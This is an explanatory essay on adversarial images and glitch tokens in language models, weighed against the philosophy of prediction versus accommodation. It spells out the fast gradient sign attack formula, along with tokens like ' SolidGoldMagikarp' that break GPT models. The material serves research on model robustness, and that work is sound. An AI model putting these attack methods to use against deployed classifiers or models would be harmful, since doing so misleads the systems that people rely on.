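# Which explanations of adversarial and anomalous model behavior were predictive rather than post hoc

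## What makes an explanation of strange model behavior predictive rather than post hoc?

A neural network's behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on examples. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data but don't set the weights by hand, and a trained network can behave in ways they neither intended nor expected. Two of these surprises have drawn a good deal of research and several explanations. Image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture, make mistakes after changes too small for a person to see. Language models, which continue a text, fail to repeat certain odd strings that a person could easily copy. An explanation can fit every known case and still be no help in predicting new ones, so it matters whether anyone has used it to find cases that nobody had seen.

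Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the image failure in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named the altered pictures "adversarial examples". They took pictures that AlexNet, then a well-known classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. In one randomly chosen batch, every altered picture was labelled "ostrich". The most famous case is from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who tested GoogLeNet, a classifier built at Google. They changed each value in a photograph of a panda by .007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the result. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence,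 though a human viewer could not see the difference.

Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy much less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Any explanation therefore has to be about particular directions of change.

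When asked to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", a GPT-3 model famously output the word "distribute". Cooper and Watkins, in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported a set of such strings, now known as glitch tokens, for OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Many of the strings also made GPT-3 give different outputs to the same prompt at temperature zero, a setting at which the output should never vary.

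### Scores and gradients

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and color. From these it computes a score for every possible label and picks the label with the highest score. A last step, called softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. "Confidence" refers only to these numbers, such as the 57.7% for "panda".

The simplest classifier is linear, and its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If a picture has three pixels with the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and the weights for "panda" are 2, −1 and 0.5, the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.25. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01. The gradient of the score with respect to the picture lists the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. For a linear classifier, these rates are the weights.

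Someone who wants to lower the panda score, and who may move no pixel by more than 0.01, can read the best attack off the gradient: first pixel down, second pixel up, third pixel down. The score falls by 0.01 × (2 + 1 + 0.5), or 0.035. The cap on the change to any single pixel is the bound that researchers write as epsilon. (Szegedy and colleagues measured size differently, by the overall length of the change, and looked for the shortest one that would work.)

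A deep network passes the picture through many layers to produce a score, and its gradient differs from picture to picture. Backpropagation, a standard technique, still finds the gradient with little computation. Training uses backpropagation to find the rate at which the network's error changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture slightly to increase the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the gibbon, does this in one step.

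A gradient describes only what happens close to the starting point. In the three-pixel example, the rates stay the same however far the pixels move, because the score is a weighted sum. In a deep network, the rates may change along the way, and explanations of adversarial examples disagree about how much they change over a step of size epsilon.

### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into units called tokens and gives the model an index number for each, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. Many tokenizers, including those of GPT-2 and GPT-3, get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single characters, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a body of text into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the desired size.

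The procedure is easy to carry out by hand. Suppose the text contains "carp" four times, "car" three times and "tar" twice. Every word starts as single letters. The pair "a" and "r" occurs in all nine words, so it merges first.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + r | 9 | c-ar-p, c-ar, t-ar |
| 2 | c + ar | 7 | car-p, car, t-ar |
| 3 | car + p | 4 | carp, car, t-ar |

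After three merges, "carp" is a single token, while "tar" still takes two. A word that never occurred in the text, such as "cart", becomes "car" plus "t". The GPT tokenizers merge bytes instead of letters and continue until they have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They also attach the space before a word to the word itself, which is why " SolidGoldMagikarp" starts with a space. Without that space, the string is several tokens instead of one.

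The text used to build the vocabulary can differ from the text used to train the model. If "carp" were common in the first but missing from the second, it would stay in the vocabulary with its index number, but the model would not have trained on it. Such a token is under-trained, and under-training is the leading candidate explanation for glitch tokens.

Each token has an input embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training that the model looks up when the token appears in its input. After the last layer, the model has a final vector that summarizes the text so far, and it uses this vector to score every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final vector, with the candidate's output embedding supplying the weights. If the final vector is (1, 2), a token with output embedding (0.5, 1) scores 2.5, and a token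 with (1, −1) scores −1. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Some models use the same vectors as input and output embeddings, which are then called "tied".

Apart from any weight decay, training changes an input embedding only when its token appears in the text, so the input embedding of a token that never appears stays close to its random starting value. Training changes output embeddings at every step, because it raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all the others. A token that never comes next only has its score lowered. With tied embeddings, the same vector serves as both input and output embedding, so both effects apply to it.

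### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued for well over a century about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from being fitted to it afterwards. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) opens its survey of the debate with three scientists. The first derives a surprising consequence from her theory, tests it and turns out to be right. The second collects evidence and then alters her theory to fit it. The third does the same in secret, then announces as a prediction the result she already has. Nearly everyone feels that the third scientist has cheated. But if fitting a theory to known evidence supports it as much as a successful prediction does, she has lied only about the order of events, and her theory is as well supported as she claims.

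Fitting an explanation to the facts is usually called accommodation. The view that prediction is worth more is called predictivism, and its defenders have had trouble saying exactly what counts as a prediction. The oldest answer requires the fact to be novel, meaning that nobody knew of it when the theory appeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos held versions of this view, and that Mercury's orbit soon raised a problem for it. Astronomers had known about the slow drift of the orbit long before Einstein published general relativity. On the usual account, Einstein did not use the drift in building the theory, and the theory gave the right value. It seems odd to give the theory less credit because the measurement was old.

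Elie Zahar and John Worrall therefore judged novelty by how a theory was built rather than by when a fact became known. A fact is use-novel for a theory if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if the fact was already known. Jarrett Leplin and others have objected that this makes a theory's worth seem to depend on what the theorist was thinking. Worrall's mature view avoids this problem because its test is whether the theorist needed the fact to build the theory, which can be determined from the theory's structure.

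His standard example is the wave theory of light. Its core claim is that light is a wave in some medium, which leaves the wavelength of each color open. A physicist can calculate the wavelength of sodium light by shining a sodium lamp through two slits and measuring the bright and dark fringes. The theory with that wavelength filled in is bound to fit the fringes, because the wavelength was calculated from them. The fringes therefore support this completed theory only if something else supports the core claim. But if the completed theory also correctly predicts the result of a different experiment, such as one with a single slit, that result supports the core claim, because no number was left to adjust.

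Explanations of network behavior can have free parameters. Suppose someone proposes to recognize bad tokens by some property of their embeddings and sets the cut-off so that it catches the bad tokens already on a list. Catching those tokens doesn't test the proposal, because the cut-off was chosen to catch them. A better test is to apply the method to another model without changing the cut-off.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a different reason to care. Measurements contain noise, and a theory that follows its data too closely has fitted the noise along with the pattern. Ten points on a graph will usually lie near some simple curve. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through every one of them exactly, and it will probably do badly on the eleventh. Hitchcock and Sober use a rule from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike,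 which estimates how well a family of curves will predict new data:

log Pr(data | best-fitting curve in the family) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term rewards a close fit, and the second penalizes each parameter used to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells their story of two scientists with the same data. Penny proposed her theory after seeing part of the data and then predicted the rest, while Annie saw all of it before proposing hers. Penny's successful prediction adds no evidence if both arrived at the same theory, or if anyone can calculate the Akaike score of each theory. It does count as evidence when outsiders cannot check how the theories were developed, because a theory that overfitted the first batch of data is unlikely to predict the second correctly. On this account, accommodating known data is a fault only when the method used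 has no guard against overfitting.

Machine learning has a version of this guard, in which engineers hold back some examples during training and then test the network on them. Douglas and Magnus cite the philosopher Paul Churchland on a network that learns to tell rocks from mines by sonar. If the network has too much internal structure, it can store each training example separately, which leaves it unable to classify new ones. People who explain networks also risk fitting their explanations too closely to the cases they have seen, and no automatic procedure holds back data from them.

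A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows how strongly people can feel that prediction deserves more trust than explanation after the fact. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would bet with the second person on the last toss, since an unnoticed method is far more likely than 99 lucky guesses in a row. In Marc Lange's version, the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, and the two people seem about equally trustworthy on the hundredth. Lange argues that the ordinary sequence looks like an arbitrary string of separate claims, where the truth of one doesn't support the next, and that a successful prediction is a sign that something connects them. We don't need that sign when we can already see the connection. A catalogue of misbehaving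 tokens with a separate explanation for each would be an arbitrary string in Lange's sense, even if every explanation were true.

### The case that it makes no difference

Many philosophers think the distinction is a mistake, or close to one. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were good for impressing the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that it looks real because people who propose a theory before the evidence is in usually have some other ground for it, which people who propose one afterwards often lack. On his view, that ground gives the theory its extra support, and the timing adds nothing. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) names Keynes and Colin Howson as defenders of the view that prediction and accommodation (fitting a theory to evidence already known) do not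 differ in evidential worth.

A claim constructed from the evidence can still be one that would have failed had it been false. Howson's best example is an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws a ticket, notes its color, puts it back, and repeats this many times. If 30% of the draws are black, they propose that about 30% of the tickets are black. This hypothesis comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. Deborah Mayo makes a similar point with the average test score of a school class. Because the average is calculated from the students' scores, the claim about it is built to fit them, but it is also certain to be right.

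Howson also explains why prediction looks better in some cases. Suppose two frameworks are equally plausible at the outset. One implies the evidence, while the other has a free parameter that its defenders set using the evidence. Once the parameter is set, the second framework makes a stronger claim than before, so it can be no more probable than it was. The first framework is therefore at least as probable as the fitted version of the second. This follows from ordinary probability, regardless of when anyone learned the evidence. Howson and Worrall reach nearly the same verdict on such cases, and both base it mainly on the free parameter.

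Dellsén argues that accommodation, or building a theory around existing data, has an advantage too. A scientist who has staked her reputation on a prediction has a motive to tamper with the data, but she has no theory to protect if she builds one only after the data come in. He does not think this cancels the advantages of prediction. Tampering is less of a worry when a model's weights are public and anyone can rerun the prompt, and more of a worry when a company can change or withdraw the model at any time.

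Most defenders of prediction no longer claim that it is better in itself. They make the weaker claim that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that is good in a theory, a claim Roger White has described as uncontroversial. Peter Lipton suggests that this other good is the absence of fudging. A theorist who must make a theory fit known data is tempted to bend it, and is a poor judge of how far she has bent it. For example, when chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of phlogiston, the stuff that burning was supposed to release, made their theory fit the finding by proposing that phlogiston had negative weight.

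Douglas and Magnus put the most emphasis on the fact that judges are imperfect. The argument for parity works best when a reader can see the whole theory, count its adjustable parts and check how the evidence bears on each, as with Howson's urn. Most working science doesn't allow this, and there a successful prediction is a check that people can apply without first agreeing on what makes a theory simple or unified. Douglas and Magnus call their position pluralist because the check guards against several faults at once and no single formula replaces it. They add that a correct forecast with no explanation behind it gives little assurance. Bode's law, a formula for the spacing of the planets, was right about Uranus and the asteroid belt but missed Neptune badly, and because nobody had a mechanism for it, astronomers could easily dismiss the earlier successes as flukes.

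Ordinary intuition does not settle whether predicting results supports an explanation more than fitting it to results already seen. Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, gave 101 people a story about two doctors. One named a disease and said in advance which three of twenty tests would come back positive. The other saw the same results first and then named a different disease. Based on their written reasons, 29 participants found the first doctor's diagnosis more probable, 13 favored the second's, and 59 found the two equally probable, mostly because the evidence was the same for both.

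For explanations of neural networks, the weaker claim seems right, and Douglas and Magnus's argument fits unusually well. These explanations are often a sentence or two about "linearity" or "rare tokens", and it is hard to say how many adjustable parts such a sentence has. People usually write them after seeing many strange cases, and a reader cannot tell from the fit alone how much an explanation was adjusted to match those cases. The parity argument is still partly right, because an accommodated fact can be good evidence if the explanation could not have been adjusted to fit the opposite result. Otherwise it is weak evidence.

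Glitch tokens show how easily a reader can mistake a post hoc explanation for a predictive one. A reviewer looking back at the discovery, on the forum where it was published, observed that the mechanism was obscure at first but had since become clear: the tokenizer had created tokens that rarely or never appeared in the training data. The reviewer added that the behavior no longer seems surprising once you know this, which smacks of hindsight bias, and asked what else might happen that would seem completely bizarre beforehand but unremarkable afterwards. Any explanation that fits, true or false, can make the behavior feel predictable in hindsight, so that feeling isn't evidence for this one. To test the explanation, somebody has to write down what it implies before checking whether those implications hold.

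### Four tests

The debate yields four questions to put to any claim that an explanation predicted something.

1. The date test: was the case still unknown when the explanation appeared?
2. The construction test: could the authors have reached the explanation without the case?
3. The rivals test: would competing explanations have led people to expect something else?
4. The detail test: how much did the prediction specify?

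The date test is easy to apply because publication dates usually settle it. Worrall thinks timing itself is irrelevant, and he may be right in principle. Douglas and Magnus reply that his own criterion needs a theory with clear mathematical structure. When the structure is unclear, they argue, the best available guarantee that nobody used a fact to build the theory is that nobody knew it yet. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network also fools others, even some trained on different data. Any explanation from 2014 or later therefore fails the date test on transfer, even if it explains transfer well.

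Such a case may still pass the construction test, which asks whether someone could have reached the explanation without using the case. The first things to look for are cut-offs and other tuned numbers, followed by a search through many candidates. Mayo discusses a study that compared a long list of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with a long list of later traits, such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many pairs, chance alone would probably produce some. Similarly, if someone tests enough properties on a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one of them will pick out the tokens that trigger strange behavior.

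The rivals test comes from Alan Musgrave, who counted a consequence as novel only if the best competing theory did not also imply it. Popper's demand for risky predictions and Mayo's for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would probably fail, are similar requirements. Any current explanation would lead us to expect that another classifier can be fooled by an invisible change, so confirming this doesn't favor one explanation over another. The test is limited because a later rival may explain the same result, so a pass counts only against the competitors available at the time.

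The detail test has three grades. The loosest prediction is that something will fail, for example that this model's vocabulary contains some tokens it cannot repeat, or that some change of size epsilon will fool this classifier. Strittmatter and colleagues compare this kind of prediction to saying that at least one red car will pass during hours of watching a busy road. A tighter prediction names the input, either a particular token or the exact pattern of pixel changes. The tightest also gives the resulting behavior, such as the output "distribute" or the label "gibbon". An explanation can predict well at one grade and predict nothing at the next, and calling it "predictive" without giving the grade hides this.

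The strength of a successful prediction also depends on what kind of new case it concerned. Most often the case is a new input to the same model, such as another picture or token, which is the least demanding test. Douglas and Magnus remark that nobody is impressed when a desk that measured 150 centimeters yesterday measures 150 again today, and a hundredth photograph misread by the same classifier can be almost as unsurprising. A new model is a harder test, particularly if it has a different architecture, tokenizer or body of training data, because the explanation can't rely on whatever was peculiar to the first model. Mario Alai, another philosopher in the debate, includes this idea in his definition of novelty, under which a fact counts for more the less it resembles the facts that went into the theory.

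An intervention changes the supposed cause and leaves everything else alone. If a token fails because it was missing from the training data, then training the same model again on text that contains the token should fix the failure. If the retrained model still cannot repeat the token, the token's absence from the data did not cause the failure, even if the explanation had helped find many other failing tokens. Tests on new inputs and new models cannot identify the cause by themselves, because a property that merely accompanies the cause will predict new failures just as well.

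## What new adversarial images did the linearity hypothesis predict?

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples by a slow search. For a picture x and a wrong label chosen beforehand, they looked for the change r that made this total as small as possible:

c × (length of r) + (the network's error on x + r if the wrong label were the right one)

The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the image toward the wrong label, and the number c sets the balance between them. An optimization routine called L-BFGS lowered the total, computing a new gradient at each step. The researchers repeated the search with different values of c until they found a small change that produced the wrong label.

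They pictured adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the space of possible images, which random sampling around a photograph would hardly ever hit. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line even though every point on the line has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Pockets could likewise lie close to nearly every image and almost never turn up in a test set.

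This describes where adversarial examples are, but not what causes them. To look for a cause, the team calculated an upper limit on how far each layer of a network can stretch a small difference between two inputs. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, prepared for a statistics reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, Shalizi (2014) found this unpersuasive, because little can be learned about the surroundings of any particular picture from a limit that holds over the entire input space. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the usual guess at the time was that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting. A network that bends its boundaries sharply around its training examples would leave small, irregular regions with the wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the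 opposite with their linearity hypothesis, which holds that the networks are too linear.

### The sum of many small changes

The argument starts with a linear classifier. As in the three-pixel example, the attacker does best by moving every input the full ε, in the direction that the sign of its weight gives. For n inputs with weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, the score then rises by

ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|wₙ| = εmn

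where m is the average size of a weight. No pixel moves by more than ε however large the picture is, but the score moves in proportion to the number of pixels, provided that the weights don't shrink as the pictures grow. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one.

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 gray pixels with values between 0 and 1. If m is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, the score rises by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. Adding 3.92 to one label's score while the other scores stay the same multiplies that label's odds by e^3.92, or about 50, which would raise its probability from 10% to about 85%.

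If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, the 784 terms are as large as before, but about half raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The average effect is zero. If all the weights have the same size, the typical effect (the standard deviation) is εm√n, which here is 0.1 × 0.05 × 28 = 0.14. The deliberate change therefore has √n times the effect of the random one, or 28 times for a digit. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values, so the ratio is about 388. Unequal weights lower the ratio a little (28 becomes about 22 if the weights follow a bell curve), but it still grows with √n.

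### From a weighted sum to a deep network

So far the argument covers only linear classifiers. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a neuron as a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through an "activation function". Activation functions make a deep network nonlinear. Without them, it would reduce to one weighted sum per label. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers choose activation functions that are nearly linear because these make training easier. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Even the older S-shaped sigmoid is nearly straight in the middle, and engineers take care to keep its inputs in that range most of the time.

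A network of ReLU or maxout units is exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space. The hypothesis needs more than that, since a function made of tiny straight pieces can wiggle as much as any curve. It needs the slopes to stay roughly the same over a step of size ε. If they do, the network's error J after a change η is approximately

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the error at input i. This is a weighted sum again, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the attacker's best choice has the same form as before:

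η = ε × sign(g)

This formula, called FGSM, produces an adversarial image without a search. For a linear classifier with two labels, it is exact and gives the most damaging change that the bound allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25.

The linearity hypothesis could have failed for deep networks. If the gradient at the original image had poorly predicted the effect of changing pixels by a quarter of the range from black to white, the small effects computed from that gradient would not have added up, and the networks would have given many of the altered digits the same labels as before. The team tried the attack on several kinds of classifier.

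| Classifier | Data | ε | Error after FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear scores, no hidden layers) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
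| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The team rescaled its pixel values to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε = 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation. The changes to the digits are not really "imperceptible", since a person can easily see a change of 0.25, though the digit stays readable.

### What the hypothesis had to fit

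Three of the facts that the linearity hypothesis explains were published a year before it. They are the gap between the effects of random and adversarial changes, which the factor of √n accounts for; the weakness of shallow softmax models, which Szegedy and colleagues had already fooled; and the transfer of adversarial images between models. None of the three counts as a prediction, but some are stronger evidence for the hypothesis than others.

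The vulnerability of softmax regression is good evidence for the linearity hypothesis, even though it was already known. A softmax regression has no hidden layers, and its decision boundaries cannot curve into pockets. If these models had been immune, the claim that linearity is enough to cause adversarial examples would have been false, and it had no parameter that could be adjusted to fit the result. Their vulnerability also counts against explanations based on depth or extreme nonlinearity.

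Transfer between classifiers required the extra assumption that an FGSM change made for one classifier points broadly in the same direction as the other's gradient. In high dimensions, the match need not be close for the change to raise the second classifier's error. Suppose two linear classifiers have weights of equal size, and the signs of those weights agree at 60% of the pixels, where chance would give 50%. The change then moves the second classifier's score by 60% − 40% = 20% of the full amount. That is 0.2 × 28 = 5.6 times the typical effect of random noise on a 784-pixel digit, and about 78 times on the color photograph.

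But the derivation of εmn doesn't imply that two networks will agree. Goodfellow and colleagues separately proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data, and that different samples of the data yield nearly the same weights. The proposal is reasonable, but they were looking for an assumption that would imply transfer, and would be very unlikely to have made this one if adversarial examples didn't transfer. On the construction test, transfer therefore supports the combined account much less than a new result would.

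### What was new

The linearity hypothesis's best candidate for a prediction is that a single gradient step can produce an adversarial image. In slides from a talk, Goodfellow (2017) lists earlier attacks on spam filters (2004) and neural networks (2013), and describes the contribution of his own 2014 paper as a "cheap, closed form attack". Before that paper, nobody had reported that the damaging change could be calculated from a formula, without a search.

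The success of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) favors the linearity hypothesis over the view that adversarial examples occupy fine pockets at very precise locations. If they did, one long step in a direction chosen at the outset would land in a pocket only by luck. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image of a 4 forward and backward along the FGSM direction. The ten label scores were conspicuously piecewise linear in the step size, ε, and once the classifier had switched to a wrong label, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples along this line formed one broad region rather than the scattered points suggested by the earlier comparison with rational numbers. Rotating an image slightly toward the gradient also produced adversarial examples, which would be strange if they existed only at precise locations.

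Another rival explanation predates the paper. In November 2014, David Choi, a listener at the meeting for which Shalizi wrote his notes, wondered whether adversarial examples might be a generic effect of very high dimensions. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so most pictures would lie close to some boundary between labels. Like the linearity hypothesis, Choi's suggestion implies that many kinds of classifier should have adversarial examples. But it doesn't predict the direction of the nearest boundary or whether the gradient points toward it, so the success of FGSM slightly favors linearity over this explanation too.

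FGSM's error rates are strong evidence that gradients remain useful over a distance of ε, but they don't establish the much stronger claim that near-linear summation over many inputs is the main cause of adversarial examples. The attack works as long as the error keeps rising along the chosen direction until the label changes, even if it rises along a curve.

FGSM does well on the detail test. It earns the middle of the three grades because its formula specifies the exact value of every altered pixel. It misses the top grade because the formula doesn't predict which label the model will give the altered image. Goodfellow and colleagues did not derive the "gibbon" label or any of the error rates in the table beforehand.

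### Agreement on the wrong label

The linearity hypothesis explains transfer by supposing that every network resembles the linear classifier for its task. If so, a linear classifier should often give an adversarial image the same wrong label as a deep network does, and a very nonlinear classifier should do so less often.

For the nonlinear case, the team used a radial basis function (RBF) network. Each label has a template, and confidence in the label falls as the input gets further from the template, so an input far from every template gets low confidence for every label. A weighted sum, by contrast, keeps growing as the input moves further in the right direction, however strange the input becomes.

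Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits against a deep maxout network and ran the ones it misclassified through a softmax regression and a shallow RBF network. The softmax model gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network 16.0% of the time. Much of that gap reflects the two models' different error rates, so the fairer comparison uses only the digits that each model also misclassified. On those, the softmax model's label matched the maxout network's 84.6% of the time, against 54.3% for the RBF network.

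This is a real test, and the difference is in the predicted direction. If the errors came from each network's own overfitting, there would be no reason to expect 84.6% agreement. But the RBF figure is also high, since guessing at random among the nine wrong labels would produce agreement only about 11% of the time. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax model 53.6% of the time, which the paper attributes, after the fact, to a strong linear component in the RBF network's behavior. A simpler explanation is that some digits look alike, so almost any classifier that misreads a damaged 4 will tend to call it a 9. This presumably accounts for some of the 84.6% as well. The paper claims only that linear behavior is a major cause of the shared mistakes, and grants that it doesn't explain all of them.

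The RBF network's results are harder to interpret than the table suggests. The hypothesis implies that a classifier far from linear should resist the attack, and Goodfellow and colleagues count the RBF network as resistant. Yet it got more than half of the altered digits wrong. Its average confidence did fall, from 60.6% on ordinary digits to 1.2% on its mistakes. A softmax over ten labels always gives its top label at least 10%, so the 1.2% comes from a different scale, designed to approach zero far from the templates. The result still favors linearity over the idea that nonlinearity causes the vulnerability, since the RBF network should then have been among the worst. But it is weak evidence that nonlinear networks in general are safe. The team tried to train deeper networks with RBF-like units, and every one that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had high error on its own training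 set.

### Two rivals that failed

Averaging twelve networks gave little protection against adversarial images, contrary to an alternative hypothesis that each network has its own quirks and averaging many would cancel them out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged them. The average misclassified 91.1% of digits when the attack used the gradient of the whole group, and 87.9% when it used the gradient of one member. The second figure is close to the 89.4% for a maxout network attacked alone, so the twelve networks share whatever weakness the attack exploits. This result adds little, because it could have been guessed from the earlier finding that adversarial images transfer between networks.

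The other alternative explanation was that ordinary classifiers are fooled because they learn only to tell labels apart. A generative model also learns what real inputs look like, so it might be confident about real digits and unsure about altered ones. The team tested a generative model, the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), which got only 0.88% of ordinary digits wrong but 97.5% wrong after the FGSM step. This shows that generative training isn't enough by itself, though the researchers allowed that another form of it might help. The result is weaker evidence about linearity, because the hypothesis predicts this failure only if the MP-DBM is nearly linear over a step of 0.25, which the paper didn't measure separately.

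### Static that looks like a digit

The linearity hypothesis also has a consequence for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. If a classifier's scores are weighted sums of pixel values, doubling every pixel value doubles the part of each score that depends on the image, so predictions become more extreme as inputs get further from the data. Random static with large pixel values should therefore receive confident labels, without any search or gradient to construct it. An RBF network should be unsure about the same static.

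In December 2014, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed that deep networks can be almost certain about meaningless images. According to Shalizi's summary, they made the images mostly with evolutionary algorithms that selected pictures for high confidence. The linearity hypothesis added the prediction that such images should be everywhere and take almost no effort to make, but their existence was already known.

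Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above one half. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression made it on 59.8% and the RBF network on none. To make noise that a CIFAR-10 classifier would give a chosen label, they added a small multiple of that label's gradient to a noise image. A single attempt succeeded 75.3% of the time on average across the ten labels, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. The evolutionary method had needed tens of thousands of generations.

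I would expect this to be better known as evidence, because it carries the hypothesis to a different kind of failure.

The pocket view concerns the close surroundings of real pictures, so it implies nothing about static. The maxout network was fooled far more often than the purely linear softmax model, although the softmax model should have been fooled most often if linearity were the full explanation. This may be because depth can enlarge scores as well as make them nonlinear, but the hypothesis as stated doesn't include that effect.

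### Which came first, the idea or the experiment?

Goodfellow and colleagues registered no predictions in advance, so their paper is the only direct record of whether the idea came before the experiments. In it, they present FGSM as an idea they got from the linear view. Goodfellow and Szegedy had both worked on the 2013 paper, so they already knew its results well when they looked for an explanation.

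Later retellings suggest what the linearity hypothesis was meant to explain. *Lecture 16*, a set of student notes on a lecture by Goodfellow, begins with his original guess that overfitting was responsible, in which case a second network should make different mistakes. Experiments showed instead that different networks often misclassified the same adversarial example, and even gave it the same wrong label. Researchers then took the difference between an original picture and its adversarial version, added it to other clean pictures, and found that networks misclassified those too. The notes introduce linearity only after these results, which pointed to a systematic cause. *What are adversarial examples?*, another set of student notes, follows the same sequence. A lecturer may rearrange events for clarity, so this is weak evidence about the actual order.

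One apparent prediction of the linearity hypothesis may have been partly post hoc. In a linear classifier, the best change depends on the weights and not on the picture, so a change that works on one picture should work on others. The 2014 paper lists this among its conclusions. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes later work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that found "universal" perturbations, each able to fool a network on almost any image. The hypothesis was published before that work, but according to the lecture, the researchers who proposed it had already seen reusable changes on a smaller scale and built the hypothesis partly to explain them.

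This doubt applies less to FGSM. Its formula follows from the linear approximation in one line and has no tuned constant apart from ε, which left little room to fit it to existing results. Other researchers could also apply it to networks outside the 2014 paper. Akhtar and Mian report that Kurakin and colleagues did so on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found error rates of 63% to 69%. These results pass the date test whichever came first in 2014. The error rate hardly changed as ε rose from 2 to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, although a linear score would have shifted sixteen times as far at 32 as at 2.

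## Which predictions of the linearity hypothesis failed?

The flat error rate on ImageNet was one sign that the linearity hypothesis was too strong. Other researchers derived and tested further predictions, beginning with the effect of image size.

### Larger pictures

The formula εmn seems to imply that larger pictures are easier to attack, because the attacker's effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, n. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score of the unaltered picture is also a sum over pixels. If the pixel values and weights keep the same distribution as n grows, that score also grows in proportion to n, so the attacker has a larger score to overturn.

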